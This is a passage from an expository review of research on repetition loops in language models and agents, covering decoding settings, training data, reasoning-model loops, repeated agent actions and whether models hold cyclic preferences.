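Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a model text such as "I love oranges. I love" and compared the probability of "oranges" with its probability after "I love" alone. They then repeated whole sentences up to 100 times. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in a sentence. Further copies raised the average probability until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It was stronger for sentences that had a high initial probability, as a model's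 own sentences usually do. People rarely repeat a sentence immediately, and in a large collection of Wikipedia articles only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Even strings of random words became likely after ten copies. This happened in every OPT and LLaMA model they tested, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, whose count is the usual measure of a model's size).

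Yan and colleagues think models learn repetition from ordinary writing. They counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. For example, the word "crater" recurs throughout an article about a crater, so a model that raises the probability of earlier words will predict the article better. The same tendency helps a model follow a pattern, such as answering with a single letter after several questions have been answered that way. It does harm when the model has repeated its own sentence, because the model then continues that pattern too.

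### Greedy decoding, temperature and locks

Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the likeliest token. Otherwise it picks at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours likely tokens. At temperature τ, the software replaces each probability p with

p^(1/τ),

then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest token more, and as the temperature approaches 0 the result approaches greedy decoding. Many systems also use a setting called top-p, which discards unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

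In this example with made-up numbers, three words can follow each sentence. One begins another copy of the sentence, which the model always finishes. The other two are equally likely and begin something new. The table gives the chance of another copy under each setting.

| Copies so far | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1 |
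| 2 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.998 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of all five extra copies | 15% | 36% | 17% | 100% |

Greedy decoding enters the loop immediately, even though the model assigned a 60% probability to something new. If the model's unadjusted probability of repeating stays at 0.94 from the fifth copy on, a loop that reaches that point lasts about 16 more copies on average at temperature 1, and about 490 at temperature 0.5. With top-p at 0.9, it never ends, because the software has discarded both alternatives to repeating.

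Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call this a lock. They prove that no temperature above zero produces a lock on its own, and that top-p locks a token in place exactly when its probability reaches the threshold. They also fed eleven models up to 200 copies of various sentences and other snippets. With top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the snippets were still locked over the last ten copies, depending on the model, compared with none when no trimming was used.

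A loop can use up all the available tokens without being locked. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured output such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. On its default settings, it looped until it hit the limit in 59 of 360 runs. Removing the trimming but keeping the temperature at 0.6 lowered this to 53, and also raising the temperature to 1 lowered it to 24. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts under the same three conditions were 54, 40 and 0.

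The software can also penalise repetition directly. Weidmann and colleagues tested a method that lowers the chance of any token that would extend a match with earlier text, with a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the match. To protect formatting, the method ends a match at any line break, colon or quotation mark. Chen and Wang found that some loops continue because of this exception. In all 199 loops that continued despite the penalty in their tests, at most seven tokens separated one such mark from the next. They fixed this by also penalising the number of times a passage has recurred. The original penalty also lowered accuracy on maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because a correct derivation often reuses the same expressions.

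### Training data and the trained network

Researchers disagree about why language models repeat text. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) blame repetition in the training data. They sorted the texts in five collections by how often pairs of words recurred, divided each collection into six parts with the same number of words, and trained a copy of GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training data. To check that repetition in the data was the cause, they trained more models while randomly hiding repeated phrases from them, and these models repeated themselves much less.

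Other researchers look for the cause in parts of the trained network that copy earlier text. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when asked for long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model looped in seven of eight runs. In one run, it got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. Reversing the effect of one neuron (a single unit of the network) stopped the loops on the prompts used to find that neuron.

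Similar edits to four Gemma models reduced loops on new prompts and random seeds from 46 in 384 runs to 12. But the largest model needed changes to 1,062 neurons, and the neurons that seemed most responsible varied between examples. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found a general mechanism for loops.

The two accounts are compatible, since training data shapes the network. The question is how much of the repetition the data determines. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing models in September. The method starts with a random pair of tokens and repeatedly adds the model's most likely next token, given only the last two. Vera Zúñiga ran it from 96 random starts for each model and counted how many runs ended up repeating a single token forever.

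Two small models, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, were trained on the same text dataset. Pythia-160m got stuck repeating a single token from about 43% of its starting points, compared with only 5% for GPT-Neo-125m. The two families differed at every size tested, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters for Pythia and from 125 million to 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo. The two larger GPT-Neo models reached the line-break token more often than some Pythia models did, but they hardly ever got stuck there. So models of similar size trained on the same data can still differ in how often they get stuck on one token.

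Vera Zúñiga doesn't know what causes the difference, and notes that the families also differed in how their makers trained them and split text into tokens. The test is also far from normal use, because the models could take in only the last two tokens. In a companion study that raised this to sixteen, four of the six models never got stuck this way from any of the starts tested. Li and colleagues have stronger evidence about causes because they changed the training data and observed the result. The census suggests their explanation is incomplete, at least for this narrow kind of repetition.

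### What larger models changed

In 2021, one participant in an online discussion of repetition said that the problem didn't seem to improve with scale. The participant argued that people thought it had improved because they used methods of picking tokens that were designed to hide it. Another participant expected larger models to make the "initial misstep" into a loop less often, but still to predict more repetition once a text had become highly repetitive, because that prediction would then be correct.

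Li and colleagues measured the effect of model size on repetition two years later, using greedy decoding and the OPT family. Repetition fell sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then flattened out, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Yan and colleagues found that self-reinforcement was stronger in larger models. These results fit the second participant's prediction quite well: larger models started fewer loops, but the loops they did start were at least as self-reinforcing.

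By then, chatbots trained to follow instructions seldom looped in ordinary use. Li and colleagues tested whether this training was the reason. In text from Llama 2, about 48% of adjacent word pairs duplicated an earlier pair. Further training on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition cut this to 15%. Training on instructions built from Wikipedia articles, which repeat more, raised it to 54%. The instruction format therefore didn't reduce repetition on its own, and the difference probably came from how repetitive the answers were.

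Weidmann and colleagues found in 2026 that larger models still repeat themselves less, but that repetition remained a problem in models with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. They tested compressed versions of these two models, and compression tends to make repetition worse.

### Looping returns in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and many of them loop heavily. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on problems from the AIME, an American maths contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. The table gives the results under greedy decoding.

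| Model | Parameters | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ (OpenThinker3's teacher) | 32 billion | 4% |

Larger models looped less within each family. The OpenThinker3 models are distilled, meaning they learned from text written by another model, their teacher. A student that perfectly learned its teacher's probabilities would loop no more than the teacher. The smaller student looped over seven times as often, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. The smaller student also looped more on hard problems, in 51% of attempts compared with 13% on easy ones.

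*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found a similar effect of model size among failed attempts at AIME problems. It counted a loop whenever a model returned to a line of reasoning it had already found to be wrong. Under greedy decoding, 83% of failures by a 1.5-billion-parameter model contained a loop, compared with 52% for a 7-billion-parameter model. With top-p sampling, the figures were 48% and 38%.

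Reasoning models may be especially prone to loops because their training text is full of backtracking and restating. Pipis and colleagues found that reasoning models in the Qwen and Phi-4 families looped a lot, while related models trained only to follow instructions looped very little.

### Two ways for a learning error to cause a loop

Pipis and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task to see how errors in learning cause loops. The model has to walk from a start point to a hub, choose one of five paths, and follow it to the end. Only one path leads to the goal. In the training examples, each step goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

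Every step is easy to learn except the choice of path at the hub. A model that can't tell which path is right will divide the 0.7 equally among the five and give each 0.14. Jumping back to the start keeps its 0.3, so greedy decoding jumps back. The model then walks to the hub again, faces the same choice, and jumps back again. In general, if going back has probability p and the model can't distinguish n ways forward, greedy decoding goes back whenever

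p > (1 − p)/n.

The trained models behaved much like this. Under greedy decoding, they reached the correct end only 5.48% of the time, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion". In economics, a risk-averse person prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff, but this case involves no payoffs. The 0.3 for going back is how often the training examples went back. Going back is the most likely choice because the model, unsure among the five other options, splits the remaining 0.7 between them.

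The second mechanism doesn't require a hard choice. In another version of the task, the training examples show a path chosen at random, followed by a return to the start and another try if the path is wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model is slightly off, giving perhaps 0.25 to one path and 0.15 to another, and it tends to favour the same paths each time it returns to the start. With greedy decoding, it therefore keeps taking the same wrong path.

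Self-reinforcement can't fully explain this. The model's second choice also stayed the same in about 60% of consecutive visits to the hub. Greedy decoding never took that choice, so the text contained no record of it to reinforce. A real reasoning model did something similar on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again.

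Raising the temperature almost completely fixes the second kind of loop. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 44% of cases, compared with about 99% at the higher temperatures tested. At temperature 1, the model's walks took 29.6 steps, about the same as a perfect learner's 29.9. Raising the temperature helps much less with the hard choice. In a version whose training examples also explored wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal only 72% of the time. The random picks got the model out of the loop but didn't help it identify the right path.

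Pipis and colleagues also found that a small amount of repetition in the training data can produce self-reinforcement. When they replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only looped, the resulting model's probability of going back climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. This supports Li and colleagues' emphasis on training data, although the loop began for a different reason.

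### Loops of numbers and loops of statements

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) disagree with Pipis and colleagues about how model size affects looping. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes, and found no significant correlation between model size and looping. Their main comparison used settings that were more random than greedy decoding, which may account for some of the disagreement.

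Their results also suggest that the effect of size depends on what the model repeats. In the Qwen3 family, loops of repeated statements fell from 10.4% of responses at 8 billion parameters to 5.4% at 14 billion and 4.3% at 32 billion. Over the same sizes, loops of repeated digits rose from 18.9% to 22.0% and then 26.4%. Statement loops also became rarer with size in the distilled Qwen models that both teams tested. So the pattern that Pipis and colleagues found may hold for loops in verbal reasoning but not for those in long calculations, though two families are not much evidence.

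Statement loops usually begin before any wording repeats. The model gets stuck, writes "But" or "Wait", and repeats the same reasoning in new words. Duan and colleagues built a detector that uses the model's internal activity to predict these loops. It predicted 64% to 76% of them, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the text began to repeat, but also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal runs.

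Two of the leading commercial models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on about 5% to 7% of the LoopBench problems, almost always on digits. Neither looped on the AIME problems.

Models from 2026 still loop in some conditions. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked the largest Gemma 4 model to list the episodes of *The Wire*, it looped in five of eight runs with reasoning on and in none with reasoning off. Given more tokens, the two larger models sometimes fell into what the researchers call doom looping, in which a model keeps correcting itself about a fact it can't recall. Editing neurons didn't solve this, because the edits couldn't supply the missing fact. Chen and Wang tested three models on default settings, including the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B, and found 233 loops in 1,780 runs.

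Companies that sell models take the problem into account. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower settings may cause looping, particularly on complex maths and reasoning. The software developer Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports that two newer Gemini models ignore the temperature setting. *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, estimates that 3% to 5% of the model's answers to logic and coding problems looped. In one case the model checked one huge number after another until it ran out of tokens. The 3% to 5% figure is one customer's estimate, and none of the studies above gives a rate for the strongest models of late 2026. It would be a mistake to assume that those models loop as often as Qwen3 or Gemma 4.

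### Likely tokens and preferred outcomes

A language model ranks tokens by probability, and greedy decoding picks the most probable one. This is a ranking of what is likely to come next, which can differ from any ranking of outcomes. In the artificial task, the model gives a total probability of 0.7 to going forward and 0.3 to going back, but greedy decoding goes back because the 0.7 is split among five paths. If there were only one path forward, its token would get the full 0.7 and greedy decoding would go forward. An agent that preferred to go back would do so regardless of the number of paths.

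A behaviourist could reply that the model and its software together choose one token when others are available, which is all that revealed preference requires. Some goal will fit those choices, as it will for any language model whose software always picks the likeliest token. But raising the temperature from 0 to 1 can remove the supposed preference without changing the network. Self-reinforcement and errors in learning explain why the loop depends on this setting, without referring to any preference of the model's.

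The reasoning model that keeps restarting the problem about divisibility by 22 is a harder case, because we naturally describe it as trying to find the answer. But that is a single, consistent goal. The model returns to the same contradiction because it repeats its mistake, so we don't have to suppose that it prefers the first attempt to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

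Training could in principle give a model preferences about outcomes, since developers often reward reasoning models for correct answers. Pipis and colleagues compared two versions of Phi-4-reasoning, from before and after a small amount of such training. Under greedy decoding, the earlier version looped in 43% of its responses and the later one in 45%. This model was therefore already looping before it was trained with rewards, though results from one lightly trained model aren't enough to conclude that rewards never cause loops.

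## Repeated and undone actions in language-model agents

An agent that repeats an action gets a result each time, so unlike a model that repeats a sentence, it has new information that could lead it to stop. It may continue because it has lost the record of what it did, wrongly believes that another try will work, or is copying its own earlier actions, much as the model copies its earlier sentences. It may also have changed its ranking of the outcomes. Only this last explanation could involve a preference cycle.

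### What researchers count as a loop

Researchers define action-level loops differently, so we can't compare their percentages directly. Chen and colleagues count a call as looping if it repeats an earlier call and gets the same result. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) starts counting the third time an agent takes the same action in the same state. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires three identical calls in a row, whatever their results.

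*TIDE* (2026), a February paper on how agents improve during a task, defines a cycle as a series of actions that returns to its starting state without passing through any other state twice. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. The paper doesn't count the first cycle as looping, because the agent may learn from it, but it does count immediate repeats of the same cycle. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that belong to these repeats. Suppose the reverser raises and lowers its time limit three times in a row during a run of ten actions. The first round trip doesn't count, but the other four edits do, so the loop ratio is 40%.

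The table applies these four rules to the retrier and the reverser, assuming that the reverser gets the same reply whenever it makes the same edit.

| Rule | First looping action by the retrier | First looping action by the reverser |
|---|---|---|
| Same call and same result as before | Second search | Third edit |
| Same action in the same state for the third time | Third search | Fifth edit |
| Same call three times in a row | Third search | None |
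| Same cycle twice in a row | Second search | Third edit |

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses a looser rule that also covers steps repeating the same intent in different words without making progress. A language model can judge whether steps do this.

Rules that detect loops without checking what each action did can flag sensible behaviour. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* found repetition in 12.4% of one unnamed model's samples and 28.9% of another's, and gives the example of an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. If each command moved the agent one step north, it was making progress.

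### When it makes sense to try again

Suppose an agent thinks a command is equally likely to be permanently broken or merely unreliable, and that an unreliable command works half the time. After n failures, the probability that the command is merely unreliable is

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ),

and the chance that the next try works is half of that. This chance is 1 in 6 after one failure, 1 in 10 after two, 1 in 18 after three and 1 in 34 after four. If success is worth 20 times the cost of a try, the agent should try again after the third failure and give up after the fourth.

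Now suppose the agent can remember only its latest failure. It always puts the chance of success at 1 in 6, so it never gives up. It has the same preferences as the agent that stops, and each try is reasonable given what it remembers. Lost memory can therefore produce an endless loop without any incoherence in the agent's preferences.

Real agents also make useful repeat calls. When Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, with a shortened history, about 30% of its repeated calls returned something new. An agent can also repeat itself pointlessly and still complete the task. The agent in *Stop Going in Circles* repeated itself in 44 of 134 household tasks and completed 14 of those 44. It also repeated itself in 51 of 100 cooking tasks and completed 7 of those 51.

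### Losing the record of an action

The software that runs an agent often replaces older parts of the history with a summary so that a long task fits in the context window. When Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, the share of runs containing a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3%.

An experiment with 300 rebuilt histories tested whether missing records caused the repetition. Each history had two versions, one with the agent's most recent completed call and its result, and one without them. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Because the model and the task were the same in both versions, this is strong evidence that losing a record can cause repetition.

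Another experiment compared 150 points where the agent had looped with 80 where repeating a call was reasonable because an earlier identical call had returned a different result. The table shows how often the agent made the call, depending on what its history contained.

| History | Looping points | Reasonable retries |
|---|---|---|
| Ends before the agent first made the call | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent had proposed the call | 73.9% | 66.7% |
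| The same, plus a note of what the call would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| Full history, including the earlier call | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history without the earlier call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

When given the full history, the agent made reasonable retries about three times as often as pointless ones. An agent that simply liked making the call would have no reason to distinguish between them.

But lost records can't explain every loop. Qwen3-8B still looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history. Giving it summaries with a ledger of its past actions didn't help, and it looped in 62.7% of those runs. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, looped in about 44% of runs with or without summaries.

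Chen and colleagues found a similar effect of summaries in Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, though still a generation behind the best of late 2026. On the 139 tasks long enough to trigger a summary, the model looped in 33.1% of runs with its full history and 61.9% with summaries. The software summarised the model's history after only 1,400 tokens, far sooner than most developers would, so we can't infer from these figures how often the model loops in ordinary use.

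### Copying a failed call

Keeping a record of past actions can also make a model more likely to repeat them. Gumaan gave six small models a choice of four actions, one of which was a call that would fail. On average, the models assigned the failing call a probability of 0.06 before it appeared in their history, and 0.54 after the history included the call and its error message.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral reply that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. This splits the change in the call's log-probability into two parts:

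log P(after error) − log P(before) = [log P(after neutral reply) − log P(before)] + [log P(after error) − log P(after neutral reply)].

The first bracket is the effect of having the call's wording in the history, and the second is the effect of learning that it failed. The wording accounted for 83% of the total. In a test where the models repaired programs, the error message made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the effect of the wording was much stronger, so overall they became more likely to repeat it.

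Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't reduce the effect, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of it. Deleting the whole attempt had the worst result. It made exact repeats 2.6 times as common because it put the model back in the situation where it had made the mistake.

Gumaan found that a record encourages repetition, while Chen and colleagues found that it prevents repetition, possibly because they studied different kinds of calls. Gumaan chose the failing calls, and the models were unlikely to make them at first, so copying could raise their probability a lot. Chen and colleagues studied calls that the agent had chosen itself and would probably have made again without a record. Gumaan's models were also tiny, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may copy less.

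*Probing an Embodied LLM* reports that giving an agent false feedback can reduce loops. In a simulated version of the Lockbox puzzle, the researchers sometimes told GPT-4o the opposite of what its last move had done. The model opened the box in 23.3% of trials with accurate feedback, and in about 66% when 40% of the feedback was false. The share of trials with a loop fell by about a quarter, from roughly 80%. With still more false feedback, loops became more common again and the success rate fell.

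False reports can't have taught the agent how the box works, and its goal never changed. The researchers suggest, only as a possible mechanism, that a failed move leaves the agent looking at the same state, which prompts the same response, and that a false report breaks this pattern. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o, released in 2024, is no longer among the best models.

Chen and colleagues found that two usual remedies for repeated text made action-level loops more common in Qwen3-8B. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 63.3%, and penalising repeated tokens increased it to 65.7%. This suggests that the loops are not only a form of token-level repetition.

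The timing of a remedy may matter. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, found that an agent's actions become more predictable tens or hundreds of turns before it starts to loop. They used this as a warning sign. Adjusting the temperature cut the loop rate of Qwen3-Coder-30B from 13.7% to 8.2%, and summarising the agent's history cut it to 9.6%. Summaries helped here but did harm in Chen and colleagues' tests, possibly because a summary removes text that the agent might copy but may also remove the record of what it has done.

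### Larger models and missed clicks

*TIDE* measured loop ratios on five kinds of task: stacking blocks, crossing a frozen lake with holes, solving Sudoku puzzles, doing simulated household chores and shopping online. Larger models usually looped less than smaller ones in the same family. Between the 4-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, for example, the loop ratio fell from 15.8% to 1.0% in block stacking and from 36.7% to 5.7% in online shopping. The strongest model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never exceeded 0.2%.

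The frozen lake was an exception, because the larger model in each family looped more there. The loop ratio was 37.7% for the larger Qwen3 model and 32.0% for the smaller one, and it rose from 5.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 9.5% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Yet the larger Llama crossed the lake in 44% of attempts and the smaller one in 12%, so a low loop ratio doesn't mean that an agent is doing well.

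The models' choices were less random during loops than at other times, which *TIDE* attributes to overconfidence. But copying earlier actions would also make the next action more predictable, so we can't infer from this whether the model wrongly believed the action would work.

Loops in desktop computer tasks give better evidence of mistaken beliefs. *TIDE* also analysed recordings of five systems operating a desktop computer. For four of them, about half of the looping actions were clicks, which suggests that the systems were wrong about where a button was and kept missing it. An agent that repeatedly misses a button may still have a consistent preference for pressing it.

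### Noticing a loop without escaping it

In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) tested models on a game in which the player must get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. The model has 30 steps, and at each one it sees the titles of up to 50 links and a list of the pages it has visited. The shortest path takes three or four steps in easy games and at least seven or eight in hard ones.

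They count a game as containing a loop if the model visits any page more than once. This includes sensible backtracking from a dead end, so they also measure recovery, which is how often a model wins after looping. On easy games, Gemini 3 Pro looped 13% of the time and recovered in 62% of those games. On hard games, it looped 86% of the time and recovered in only 10%. The best recovery rate on hard games was 12%, by Claude Opus 4.5, which looped in 92% of them. (The paper's main text gives 1% for Opus, but this must be a mistake. Opus won 18 of the 100 hard games and avoided loops in only 8, so it must have recovered in at least 10.)

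Models that loop equally often can differ in how often they recover. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of medium games, but Kimi recovered in 29% of those games and Llama in 17%.

The model could see the list of visited pages at every step, so lost records don't explain these loops. Ziomek and colleagues read the reasoning from 36 games by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the models nearly always noticed when they were looping. In one game, Gemini twice went from the Parthenon page to the Athens page, giving much the same argument each time. On a later visit to the Parthenon page, it wrote that Athens had led to loops, chose Ephesus instead, and later won.

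In another game, Gemini was looking for the Indian village of Rojhuwas and spent most of the last 23 steps going back and forth between the pages for Bawal and Rewari. These moves don't reveal a preference for each place over the other, although they look like the reverser's. The rules don't let a player stay on a page, so Gemini never chose between Bawal and Rewari. It chose Rewari over the other links on the Bawal page, and Bawal over the other links on the Rewari page. Gemini had one consistent goal and no better idea of how to reach it than to return to these pages, which were natural places to look for a link because Rojhuwas is in the Bawal area of Rewari district.

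A model that notices a loop and stays in it may therefore lack alternatives rather than the ability to stop. These two models are about a year old, and newer ones may recover from loops more often.

### Blocking repeated calls

Another way to study loops is to block repeated calls. Chen and colleagues added a blocker that refused to run any call the agent had already made and instead returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of runs with loops among executed calls fell from 57.3% to 5.7%. But Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, so looking only at executed calls would give the false impression that the agent had stopped trying to repeat itself. The model took almost as many steps as before, and its success rate barely changed.

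If the agent repeated calls because it expected a different result, it should have learned from the warnings. But the average number of repeated proposals per task fell only from 5.29 to 4.77. This is evidence that a mistaken belief wasn't the main cause, although the summaries may have dropped some warnings. It doesn't show that the agent preferred repeating itself, because the experiment gave it nothing to weigh against the repeated call.

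Chen and colleagues then trained the model on its own loops. They paired each looping action with the first later action that broke the loop, and adjusted the model to make the loop-breaking action more likely relative to the looping one. After this training, the model proposed repeated calls in only 13.6% of tasks.

Engineers call this method preference optimisation, but the "preference" is a label that the researchers put on each pair, and it doesn't imply that the model wanted to loop. At 250 looping points, the untrained model gave the loop-breaking action a higher probability than the looping action 49.6% of the time.

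The trained agent avoided loops partly by finishing sooner. At the same looping points, it submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. Its average run fell from 15 steps to fewer than 5, while its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Shorter runs explain only part of the drop in looping, because the agent also looped less at the same stage of a run. In two larger Qwen3 models, the same training reduced loops and raised success rates by about 7 percentage points each.

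### Agents that undo their own edits

Programmers often undo a change that didn't work, and agents have the same tools for doing so. To reconstruct what coding agents had done, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) had to track commands that undo one edit, restore one file or reset a whole project.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs of systems in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test scores the results. In nearly all the runs, the system added back code it had previously deleted. Because the scores are numbers, they can't rank program A above B, B above C, and C above A. The system must have restored the code for some other reason, perhaps because a line that was useless in one version was useful in another.

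Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, studied agents that had no good reason to keep editing. They gave two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, 60 small Java programs that were already fairly clean. A simulated user kept asking for more refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) until the agent had worked on each program ten times. The five models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than most models in the other studies but a generation behind the strongest models of late 2026.

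Most of the improvement came from the first round of edits, but the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. They added parts of programs and later removed them, and sometimes resumed editing after reporting that the work was finished. When Jiang and colleagues varied GPT-5.5's reasoning effort on one program, the model removed more of its own additions and restored more of what it had deleted at higher settings.

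Jiang and colleagues think the agents were complying with the user at the expense of the code. An agent that cares most about giving the user a change could have consistent preferences and still delete a function in one round and restore it in another. But an agent whose ranking of the two versions kept changing could make the same edits. To tell them apart, someone would have to show the agent both versions and ask which one to keep. The simulated user couldn't do this because it was instructed not to specify what the agent should change.

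## Inconsistent choices between options, and whether they outlast repetition

Researchers have asked language models to choose directly between pairs of jokes, investments and states of the world, though not between two versions of a program. The results are evidence on whether larger models have stopped repeating themselves but still choose inconsistently. If that were true, the two faults would probably have different causes, and money-pump arguments would not need to cover repetition.

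### Noise and cycles

The software around a model usually picks tokens partly at random, so three answers that form a cycle, like the cycler's, may come from one consistent ranking plus some noise.

A random utility model describes such a chooser. In the simplest version, every option has a fixed score. To compare two options, the chooser adds a random amount to each score and picks the option with the higher total. The random amounts are drawn from the same distribution for every option.

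Suppose the chooser ranks A above B and B above C, but picks A over B only 60% of the time, and B over C only 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of this kind, the odds multiply along the ranking. They are 1.5 to 1 at each step, so they are 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or 69%. If we ask each question once, the chance of getting A over B, B over C and C over A is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 ≈ 0.11.

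The reverse cycle is equally likely, so this chooser produces a cycle 22% of the time. Someone who flipped a coin for every answer would produce one 25% of the time. A chooser with a clearer ranking, who picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, would produce one about 2% of the time.

Asking each question many times separates noise from cycles, because the majorities will almost always follow the ranking. The frequencies also have to satisfy a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If the chooser usually picks A over B and B over C, then

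p(A over C) ≥ max(p(A over B), p(B over C)).

This holds because the gap between the scores of A and C is at least as large as either of the two gaps that make it up.

A chooser with several rankings can break this condition. Suppose it uses each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B for a third of the questions. Each ranking is consistent, yet the chooser picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Political theorists call this the voting paradox. However the chooser mixes rankings, these three frequencies can't add up to more than 200%, because any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices.

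| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majorities form a cycle | One ranking with equal noise | A mix of consistent rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | No | Possible | Possible |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | No | Impossible | Possible |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Yes | Impossible | Possible |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | Yes | Impossible | Impossible |

### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then sampled groups of three outcomes and calculated the probability of a cycle. It fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest. (They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.)

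This doesn't quite show that larger models lost preference cycles they once had. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were also more decisive, and a chooser produces fewer cycles if it only becomes more decisive about the same ranking, as in the drop from 22% to 2%. But a model that became decisive about contradictory preferences would produce more cycles, and that didn't happen. A single set of scores also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'.

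Cycles were rare in a narrower test too. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. None of the models could reason before answering. The test for cycles used groups of three portfolios in which the first two choices implied a ranking, and checked whether the third choice agreed with it. It always did for four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The lowest rate of agreement was 85.7%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. (The paper's text gives the lowest as 95.7%, but its table of results has the smaller number.)

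For seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for "A" and "B" directly from the network, so random picking can't explain the cycles in those models. Qwen3-8B's choices formed cycles in 4.3% of groups, and the larger Qwen3-14B's in 1.7%. The test had about 180 groups, so the difference is only about five groups.

### Contradictions that equal noise can't explain

A model that rarely produces cycles may still choose with frequencies that don't fit a single noisy ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this in seven models of up to 35 billion parameters. They asked the models about every pair within four sets of 50 items. The questions for two sets had correct answers: which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The others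 asked which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

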